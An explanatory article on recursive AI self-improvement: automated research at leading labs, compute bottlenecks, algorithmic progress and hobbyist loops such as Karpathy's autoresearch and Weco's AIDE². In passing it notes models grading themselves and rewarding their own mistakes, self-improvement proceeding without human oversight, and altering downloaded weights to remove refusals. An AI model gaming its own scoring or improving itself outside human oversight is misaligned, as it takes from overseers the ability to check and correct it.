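# Self-improving AI in private hands: whether it could spread to individuals, and the case for and against open release

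## What self-improvement and open release mean

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems design and build better successors, which then do the same, with little or no human work. No AI system has yet done this, but AI systems already do much of the work of building new ones inside the leading AI companies, and their share grew quickly during 2026. Open release means that a developer publishes a trained model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. If AI systems become able to improve AI systems, could private individuals get that ability on computers they own, and if so, should developers keep publishing capable models?

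### Good's argument and the loops that exist

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea of self-improving AI in a 1965 essay. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that it would leave human ability far behind. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

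The argument leaves out a condition. For an explosion to happen, a machine must be able to design a better one, and the gains must not shrink too fast from one generation to the next. If each generation improves on the last by 10%, ability doubles roughly every seven generations, without end. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Which pattern AI research resembles is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on computing power. Good also started from a machine that already beats people at everything, while the loops that researchers run today start well below that level.

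An improvement loop is a repeated cycle in which an AI proposes a change to an AI system, tests it and keeps it if a score improves. A 2026 survey of 1,250 papers classifies this work by what the system improves and how much of the loop still depends on people. The system may improve its behaviour in use, its weights through training, the evaluator that scores it, or the research process itself. In a bounded loop, people set the goal and the score, and the AI searches for changes that raise the score. Companies use such loops routinely, and the gains tend to level off. In an open-ended loop, the AI would also have to decide what to aim for and keep finding improvements after meeting the first goal. The survey found limits on open-ended self-improvement along every dimension that researchers have measured.

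Self-improvement depends heavily on how the AI's work is scored. The survey ranks scoring signals from formal verifiers, such as software that checks a mathematical proof line by line, down to a model's assessment of its own work. The strongest demonstrated improvements used the strongest signals. A proof checker rejects a faulty proof even if the AI finds it convincing. A model that grades itself can reward its own mistakes and learn to repeat them, and if a model learns from its own output, that output can become less varied. Even with better checking, a person or an AI would still have to choose which questions are worth testing.

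### How far the leading laboratories have got

ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that companies disagree on what counts as recursive self-improvement. Some include any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others reserve the term for AI that works fully autonomously. Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points out in the article that, under the looser definition, it has gone on for years, because researchers use one generation of models to write code for the next.

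Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, uses the strict definition. In June 2026 it published *When AI builds itself*, the fullest account so far of automated research inside a laboratory. Anthropic said there that it had not achieved self-improvement in the strict sense and that doing so is not inevitable. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain because it counts lines and ignores their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated about four times as much output with the model Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

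Tests with a fixed score give firmer evidence than a poll. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The AI rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, so the test is a nearly pure example of a bounded loop. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the 52x result doesn't mean that Anthropic now trains its real models 52 times faster. Older and newer models can still be compared because they start from identical code, and the improvement between them is steep.

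A second experiment gave the AI more freedom. Anthropic set Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: can a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one? The scoring has a floor, which is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and a ceiling, which is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. The measure is the share of the gap that a method recovers:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

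Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. Nine of them worked in parallel, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents also had more time, since two people working forty-hour weeks put in about 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. Even so, for a sum many individuals could raise, the agents made far more progress than two professionals on a research problem that came with a ready-made score.

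Evidence on research judgement is thinner. Anthropic took 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive path, showed its models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, shown how the session turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025. But Anthropic had picked those moments because the human's choice had room for improvement. On another 127 moments, where the human's next move was strong, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

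When AI makes staff faster, overall progress speeds up by less, because the parts of the work that AI doesn't speed up still take as long as before. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If AI does 90% of the work ten times faster, the whole job goes about 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did that 90% instantly, the job would go only ten times faster. Human code review is already one such bottleneck at Anthropic, where it cannot keep up with the code that Claude produces.

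Anthropic and Redwood Research, a safety research group, disagree about how large the staff speedup must be before overall progress doubles. Anthropic put it at roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood takes that to mean about a fortyfold speedup of labour, rejects it as much too high, and guesses that a fivefold speedup would be enough.

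By the autumn the companies had better measures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, covers research as a whole, not only code. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into a tree of 542 headings. Claude then studied how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude graded the degree of automation on a scale from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led", as ABC News explains, means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. None of the work reached full autonomy. The index is weaker because Claude both did the work and graded it. The 26% is still a useful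 corrective to the 80% for code, because it suggests how much of building a model lies outside writing the code.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced the same month that it had an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI was also running 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure measures how long agents run, not whether they make discoveries or produce better models.

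OpenAI's November update was more mixed. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex tasks on inference code, the software that runs trained models. Some researchers were using up to $23,000 of agent computing a day, more than the cost of Anthropic's whole supervision experiment.

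The most important outside check came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and is 1.4x when models from other laboratories are included. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. According to Globaia's summary of the findings, most of the gain came from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

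Outsiders cannot easily judge how much to rely on the doubling. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz nevertheless extrapolates from the doubling to full recursive self-improvement in perhaps less than a year, while granting that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could intervene. That forecast requires AI to go from helping researchers to replacing their judgement, and Anthropic's own tests are weakest on that step. Still, a doubled pace is a large effect, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck ahead. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July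 models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Neither company presents full automation as a goal to reach at any speed. OpenAI says rapid recursive self-improvement is not necessarily something to pursue. Anthropic's chief science officer goes further in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that, given the uncertainties about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight" (Kaplan, 2026).

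### Weights, open release and computing power

All these figures come from companies that keep their best models closed. Claude is a closed model, which means outsiders can use it only through a service that Anthropic controls. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", but many developers keep the training data and code private, so others can run the model without being able to reproduce its training. The frontier means the most capable models at a given time, open or closed.

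A copy of the weights is only a file, and using it takes computing power. Training compute is the number of calculations that go into training a model. Experiment compute is what researchers use to test ideas before and between the main training runs. Inference compute is what it takes to run the finished model.

Training a model takes far more computation than using it to write one answer. By a common rule of thumb, training a standard model takes about six calculations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, and running it takes about two per weight for every token it reads or writes. A model with 30 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore took about 1.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. Writing a thousand-token answer takes about 6 × 10¹³, or one part in 30 billion. Someone who downloads the weights gets the result of that training without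 paying for the computation, but would have to pay for the computation needed to build the next model.

### Four abilities that could spread

"Self-improving AI in private hands" can therefore mean several things, with very different requirements.

| Ability | What a person needs | What success amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Running a capable model | The weights and a computer with enough memory | The model answers questions or works as an agent on the owner's machine |
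| Altering a model | The weights, some training examples and a modest amount of further training | The model gains a skill or loses a habit, such as refusing certain requests |
| Running an improvement loop on a small model | A capable AI to propose changes, a small model to try them on, and an automatic score | The small model trains faster or scores higher |
| Building a successor that matches the frontier | Training, experiment and inference compute on a leading company's scale, with the data and research judgement to use them | A new model as capable as the best in existence |

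People often offer evidence for one of these abilities as evidence for another. The 52x speedup was in a small model's training code. It shows that an AI can run a tight loop extremely well, though it is weak evidence about building a frontier successor. METR's doubling does concern frontier models, but it happened inside a company with its own unreleased models and vast computing power, which no hobbyist has. An individual might be able to afford the $18,000 experiment, but the agents that did the work were Claude, a closed model. Lacking one ability also doesn't mean lacking another. No individual can train a frontier model, but that has no bearing on the harm someone could do by altering a downloaded one.

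Experts can seem to disagree when they are discussing different rows of the table. In the ABC News article, Thickstun observes that researchers such as the OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy ran experiments over several years in which AI models tried to train and improve other AI systems, and that these brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, replies in effect that the AI companies are now much closer to those leaps. Both can be right, since Aguirre is talking about what large companies can do with all of their research.

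The abilities connect if improvements found on small models carry over reliably to large ones, because many people running cheap loops could then find methods valuable to anyone able to afford a frontier training run. Improvements will sometimes carry over, but those in Anthropic's supervision experiment, the only case here in which agents chose their own methods, did not carry over cleanly.

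## How much computing power self-improvement needs

Anthropic writes that current trends point toward AI that builds its own successor, "given enough compute". Private individuals have very little compute, so the amount needed matters a great deal. A self-improvement loop on a home computer might make substantial progress if AI research mainly needs thinking, which a capable downloaded model can supply. But if research mainly needs large experiments, an individual would lack the computing power to run them.

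### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Economists study trade-offs of this kind with a production function, a formula that gives output from inputs. A common one in this debate is

R = (a·K^r + (1 − a)·L^r)^(1/r)

Here R is research output, K is experiment compute, L is research labour (human or AI), and a is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. The number r sets how easily one input can replace the other, and is easier to interpret when converted to the elasticity of substitution, s = 1/(1 − r). When s is above 1, extra labour can make up for missing compute, but when s is below 1, more of either input soon stops helping without more of the other.

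Suppose AI researchers increase a laboratory's research labour (L) 1,000-fold while its experiment compute (K) stays fixed. K and L both start at 1, and a = 0.5.

| Elasticity s | Calculation | Rise in research output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)² | about 266-fold |
| 1 | √1,000 | about 32-fold |
| 0.5 | 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 1,000) | about 2-fold |
| approaching 0 | the smaller of K and L | none |

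A large increase in labour can transform research or do nothing for it, depending on the value of s. At s = 0.5, even unlimited labour would only double output.

A high s would help an individual less than it seems. AI labour runs on inference compute, so a person with one graphics card is short of AI labour as well as compute for experiments. In this formula, output changes in proportion when both inputs change by the same factor, so someone with a millionth of a laboratory's experiment compute and AI labour gets a millionth of its research output, whatever s is. A high s might let a small loop speed up on fixed hardware, but a large loop would speed up too.

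Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure s in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected 27 yearly observations from four companies: OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023. For each year they estimated staff numbers, wages, the rental price of computing and the amount of research compute. Computing got much cheaper relative to wages over the period, so they examined how much the companies responded by using more of it per employee. If the companies shifted strongly towards computing, then computing and labour are good substitutes.

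On this measure, the estimate of s was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, meaning that a 1% fall in the price of computing relative to wages was associated with a rise of about 2.6% in research compute per employee. That would put AI research in the top row of the table or above it.

Ideas for a large model may need testing on a model nearly as large, and such tests take more compute as models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced raw research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its main training runs. Their estimate of s was then −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value in the bottom row of the table.

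Neither estimate is very reliable. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption fixes how many frontier experiments each company could afford, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is less reliable than they suggest. They describe the results of all their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but one check, which calculates computing prices differently, gives 0.89, and a value below 1 would mean that compute and labour are no longer good substitutes.

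The disagreement is about how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If researchers can learn what they need from a run a thousandth the size of the real one, they can do a thousand times as many with the same computing power. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage like this would not change their conclusions. To change them, the advantage would have to keep growing, for instance because AI systems became steadily better than people at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. Evidence of this would be more informative than another regression on 27 data points.

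Both economists later joined a larger group that modelled the economics of self-improvement. In a note on that work, researchers at METR (2026) say that shortages of data, training compute, inference compute or experiments could stall an acceleration. They did not find the evidence for any of these shortages overwhelming, and they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### A loop on fixed hardware

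In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating without new computers or staff. The model separates two kinds of progress that most earlier work combined. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it does on those tasks per unit of computing.

An intelligence explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do limit overall progress, as Amdahl's law describes. If only capability improves, the AI can take on more tasks, but the same computers have to run them all, with less computing power for each. Someone who downloads a better model to the same home computer has this second problem, unless the new model also needs less computing power to run.

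Each condition becomes a ratio that has to exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the yearly growth of efficiency by the yearly growth of research labour. Both are growth rates on a logarithmic scale:

0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

In other words, each doubling of total research effort so far makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just over the twofold gain required for a self-sustaining loop. The ratio for capability is 3.45, which leaves a wider margin. It comes from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, which Tadepalli converts into a share of research work. That conversion depends on how quickly very long tasks become rarer as their length increases, which is estimated from only 15 tasks of more than four hours.

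Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from their plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli cautions that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges are judgements based on weak data. The finding about efficiency is more robust. The efficiency ratio was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws, and uncertainty about how fast efficiency grows accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

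The model's largest omission is experiment compute, the factor that divided Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. Computing power in the model only runs AI researchers, and experiment compute, Tadepalli writes, "appears nowhere in the model". The calibration gives some indication of its effect. Past gains in efficiency came from growth in both experiment compute and staff, and counting both raises the growth of research inputs from 0.86 to about 1.15. Tadepalli uses 1.15 only as the top of a range. As the central estimate, it would cut the efficiency ratio to 0.8, below the threshold. The model also leaves out AI with better research judgement than any person, which could have the opposite effect, and it assumes that AI never takes over the last human tasks.

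### How fast the training bill falls

Better methods and better data let developers train equally capable models with less computation. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although much of it comes from data. They measure an improvement by its compute multiplier. A change with a multiplier of 2 gives the same result with half the training compute, or improves the result as much as doubling the compute would.

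The rate matters for individuals because it could bring today's frontier training runs within reach of tomorrow's home computers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed a simple relationship:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

The slope k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. Comparisons between models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, which share methods and data, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the best models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

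The estimate depends heavily on that slope. Using only the second Llama generation gives a fourfold improvement a year, and using only Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold one. Across the three generations, the range is from no improvement to fiftyfold.

Another analysis estimates how fast the training compute needed to reach a given test score is falling, without using the slope. For each of several scores, it draws a line through the models released from 2023 to 2025 that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model. A weighted average of the lines shows the compute falling by a factor of about 60 a year. The median line gives a factor of 16, and the analyst's overall guess was 20. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, points out that such lines are often based on a handful of models. One line implied a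 factor of 30,000 a year.

The faster figures also include distilled models, which learned from the outputs of stronger ones, whereas Ho and colleagues tried to exclude them. Including them is reasonable for an individual trying to catch up, who can learn from models that already exist. But the saving then depends on someone else having trained the stronger model, and the usual count of training compute leaves out the compute used to train it.

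The Epoch AI review estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about 10-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

### One gaming card against a frontier run

Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a top gaming card, can do roughly 210 trillion calculations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Real training jobs don't keep a card fully busy. At about 80 trillion calculations a second, the card would do 2.5 × 10²¹ in a year of non-stop work. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations would therefore take it 40,000 years, and the model of 30 billion weights described earlier, at 1.8 × 10²⁴, would take 720 years.

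If the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor g each year, the wait until one card-year is enough is

years = log(40,000) ÷ log(g)

The table also shows how large the biggest training runs would be by then. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year and has probably passed 10²⁶ floating-point operations.

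| Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait until one card-year matches a 10²⁶ run | Largest run by then, at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues) | 5.9 years | about 10³⁰ |
| 10 times (Epoch AI) | 4.6 years | about 1.6 × 10²⁹ |
| 60 times (the fastest estimate above) | 2.6 years | about 6 × 10²⁷ |

The year of training is additional. The result depends little on the card's speed. If better hardware or lower-precision arithmetic made the card four times as fast, the six-times estimate would shorten by only nine months. Memory is a bigger worry, because this card has 32 gigabytes and training needs room for much more than the finished weights.

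Algorithmic progress reduces the computing power needed to reach a fixed target, but it does little to close the gap with the frontier, because the leading companies use the same improvements and usually get them first. Even if they stopped adding computers, they could still apply each new method to a run 40,000 times larger than the card's. Fivefold growth may well not last, since a run of 10³⁰ would be thousands of times larger than any so far. But a slowdown would only stop the gap from widening.

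So within several years a home computer might be able to train the equal of a 2026 frontier model, though the best models would by then be far ahead. That would be enough for some dangers, because an ability that can do serious harm today won't become harmless just because better models exist. Most people could have a model that capable much sooner by downloading one already trained, and the price of running one is falling too.

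### Gains that appear only at large scale

The calculation assumes that a sixfold gain at the frontier is also a sixfold gain on one card. Ho and colleagues made the same assumption because they lacked the data to test it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar assumption and found large differences between scales.

Researchers took a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and measured how much more compute it needed when they replaced its modern parts with older ones. Most of the modern parts reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped, so all of them together, including the move to transformers, gave a gain of 7.9 times rather than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

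Then they trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, about 1.3 × 10²² calculations in their data, the advantage reaches 352 times. Correcting the balance between model size and training data adds another factor of 3.7, which also grows with scale. All the other improvements they counted together add a factor of 2.6.

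These multiply to a gain of about 3,360 times between 2012 and 2023. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. At a budget of 10¹⁶ calculations, the gain over roughly the same period may have been only about 20 times, which is less than computers improved in a decade.

A full year on one card supplies 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, about a fifth of that 2023 budget, so the owner would get most of the transformer's advantage. But the 10²⁶ run already has that advantage. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of increasingly large models can appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs and not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. Part of the measured progress came from applying old discoveries at larger scale. Someone trying to match a modern model on a fixed computing budget can't get that gain again, so they need new discoveries,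 and large ones have been rare.

The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million weights, and the figures for 2023 come from extending the trend across several powers of ten, an extrapolation the Epoch AI review calls heroic. The study also stops at 2023, before models trained to reason at length became widespread. Some progress at a fixed scale is clearly real. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge. From comparisons like this, Epoch AI estimates a gain of two to five times a year.

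Patel and Han (2026) ran a more direct test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, at roughly the scale an individual can afford. They trained small models on different combinations of published model recipes and public collections of training text, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ calculations, about a day and a half on the card above. Better data had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. Together they improved efficiency by a factor of only 1.57 a year. At that rate, it would take more than 23 years of progress for the card to match a 10²⁶ run.

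That is probably too pessimistic. Patel and Han left out synthetic data, distillation and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which have driven much of the recent progress, and they scored their models on fairly easy questions. Still, they measured how much public recipes and public text alone improve a small training run, and the result is far below six times a year. The higher rates look plausible for someone who can also learn from the outputs of other people's frontier models, but six years is optimistic for someone working without them.

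Scale also affects the search for improvements, which a self-improvement loop is supposed to automate. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", a remark quoted in the Epoch AI review. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that a method with great promise at large scale may look ordinary in a small test. A loop running on one graphics card would therefore tend to keep some changes that fail at larger scale and discard some that matter.

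Data may be an exception. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, noted that many past improvements in training data look like ones automated researchers could find by trying them out. That kind of work suits a loop with a clear score. But large models seem to need less careful data filtering than small ones, so the best training data for a small model may not be the best for a frontier model.

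Writing the Epoch AI review led Anson Ho to think an intelligence explosion from software alone was less likely, because rapid progress may require growing training compute. Ho doesn't think this bottleneck is strong enough to rule one out, and gives about a 15% chance that automated research could bring a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year. If that happened and the owner of a single card learned the methods, that card could match today's 10²⁶-operation training run almost at once. The companies would have the methods first, and far more hardware to use them on.

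### What the leading companies spend

Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public shows how large the difference in hardware is. The company spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first six months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). At that pace, it would spend about $18 billion a year, enough to buy about nine million RTX 5090 graphics cards at their 2025 launch price of $1,999.

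Much of that money pays for serving customers, so it overstates the research budget. If only a tenth went to research, the ratio would still be about 900,000 to one. The 40,000 cards needed to reach 10²⁶ calculations in a year would cost $80 million at launch prices, not counting electricity, buildings and the fast connections that let the cards work as one machine. Almost no individual could afford that, but many companies and every large government could.

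The gap is set to grow. Forlini (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and reads the filing as making self-improvement, or "closing the loop", the core of the business plan.

An individual could narrow the gap with a more efficient training method that the companies lack. If the method made one card do the work of ten, the owner would still need 4,000 card-years to match a 10²⁶ run. If the owner published it, a company could get the same tenfold gain on its whole training budget.

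## What one person can already run

An individual can run an improvement loop today if the model being improved is small. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy published one that runs on a single graphics card, and other people have since run it on a desktop and a laptop.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) has only three files that matter. A person writes program.md, a page of plain-English instructions for an AI agent. The agent edits train.py, which contains the design of a small language model and its whole training procedure. Neither the person nor the agent is supposed to edit prepare.py, which downloads the training text and contains the scoring code.

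The agent first trains the small model with train.py unchanged, to get a baseline. Then, according to a walkthrough by the website VibeCodeHQ, it makes a single change to train.py, saves that version, runs the training and reads the score, repeating these steps until someone stops it. Every training run lasts five minutes. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it discards it.

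The score, validation bits per byte, measures how well the small model predicts text it didn't train on. Lower is better. Because the score is calculated per byte, not per token, the agent can change how the model splits text into tokens and scores will still be comparable.

The five-minute limit allows about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred overnight. It also means the agent finds the best model that one particular computer can train in five minutes. Karpathy warns that people with different machines therefore can't compare their results.

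The default version needs more memory than a gaming PC's graphics card has. Karpathy tested it on an H100, a data-centre card, and VibeCodeHQ puts its memory use at about 45 gigabytes, even though the model has only 50.3 million weights. An RTX 5090, a gaming card, has 32 gigabytes. For smaller computers, Karpathy recommends fewer layers, smaller batches and simpler training text.

### What 700 experiments found

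Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy let an agent run for two days, and that it carried out 700 experiments and found 20 changes that sped up training. *Karpathy's Autoresearch Boosts Nanochat Training* (Blockchain News, 2026) relays Karpathy's own post, which gives the same figures and adds that the agent worked on a model of depth 12, larger than the default depth of 8. At twelve experiments an hour, one GPU would finish only 576 in 48 hours, so the run either lasted somewhat longer than two days or used more hardware than the basic version.

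The 20 changes also worked on a model of depth 24 and cut its "time to GPT-2" from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the notes to Karpathy's public training code, defines this as the time a machine with eight H100 cards needs to train a model that outscores GPT-2 across 22 tests. Training GPT-2 in 2019 took OpenAI 168 hours and cost about $43,000. The newsletter writer adlrocha, in *Auto-research*, puts the cost at $48 before the agent's changes, so the agent saved about $5 per run. A single RTX 5090 is roughly a fifth as fast as one H100 and would need about three days for the same job, if the owner could make it fit in memory.

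An agent that makes 700 attempts to improve one score will probably keep a few changes that helped only by luck. The test on the larger model is a good check against this, because the agent had not optimised for that model or for the 22 tests. Some of the gains came from fixing real oversights. According to Adlrocha, the agent found that one component, the value embeddings, had no regularisation (a standard restraint against overfitting). Skilled people had missed this for months.

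METR (2026) considers public leaderboards useful because they let researchers compare agents' progress with people's. In the week from 29 January to 5 February, before Karpathy released autoresearch, the record on the nanochat leaderboard fell from 3.04 hours to 2.76, or 9%. The agent's 11% gain in about two days was faster and needed little human attention, but people were already making the same kind of progress.

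Results on weaker machines can look more dramatic. *I Trained a Model Using Karpathy's Autoresearch* describes about 20 experiments on a MacBook Air, with simple children's stories as training text, that cut the score from 2.55 to 0.91 (lower is better). But the laptop's first model produced gibberish, so it had far more room to improve than code that experts had already tuned.

### A journalist's self-improving model

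In the WIRED article *I Built a Self-Improving AI, and So Can You*, Knight (2026) describes running autoresearch for a few days on an Nvidia DGX, a desktop computer built for AI experiments. Claude did the research, which involved a small language model. When given the words "In the beginning", an early version of the model repeated "end" over and over, and later versions were more coherent.

Knight then tried to build something useful, a model that finds and summarises research papers for a newsletter. Knight supplied about 100 old newsletter entries. Claude found more papers and wrote synthetic training examples, another AI model assessed the output, and a training service from the startup Prime Intellect improved the newsletter model by reinforcement learning. The work took less than a day. The finished model chose too many papers and its summaries were rather generic, but Knight thought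 it was surprisingly good.

This evidence is less rigorous than Karpathy's measurements in bits per byte, because one model judged the quality of the summaries and Knight judged the finished product by reading it. The experiment does show that someone without a research team can now get a custom model trained in a day, which is valuable even if the process isn't recursive.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

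A stronger result comes from the company Weco AI. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites a research agent's harness without changing the models. The harness is the code around a model that controls what the agent tries next, what it remembers and how it checks its work.

AIDE² has two loops. In the outer loop, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 reads earlier versions of the harness and their grades, then writes a new version. In the inner loop, the new harness runs on a cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash, and tries to improve code on a set of AI engineering tasks. Each task has a fixed budget in dollars, so a harness can't get a better grade by spending more. The inner agent sees a public score while it works, but the harness's grade is the average score on private data that the agent never sees. AIDE² keeps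 a new version only if its grade beats the best so far.

In eight days, the system proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two repeat runs kept fewer rewrites, two and four.

The final harness also did well on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection. It scored 1,790 on programming contests, against 1,511 for the human-built agent. It nearly doubled the human-built agent's gain on code for weather forecasting, a subject the selection tasks did not cover. Its lead on a set of machine learning research problems, 19.9% to 19.6%, was well within the margin of error.

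The improvements are sensible engineering. The original harness always built on its best solution so far, so it could get stuck. The new one pursues several strategies, and every fifth step it tries to improve the leading solution using a different strategy. It also gives the model a short summary instead of the full history. This made prompts between 7 and about 50 times shorter, which left more of a fixed budget for further attempts.

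For individuals, the most important finding may be that a better harness can partly make up for a weaker model. With $20 per run on the programming contests, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 in the new harness, while the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 in the old one. A harness is ordinary code and costs nothing to copy. On machine learning competitions, however, the new harness made no clear difference to Fable 5.

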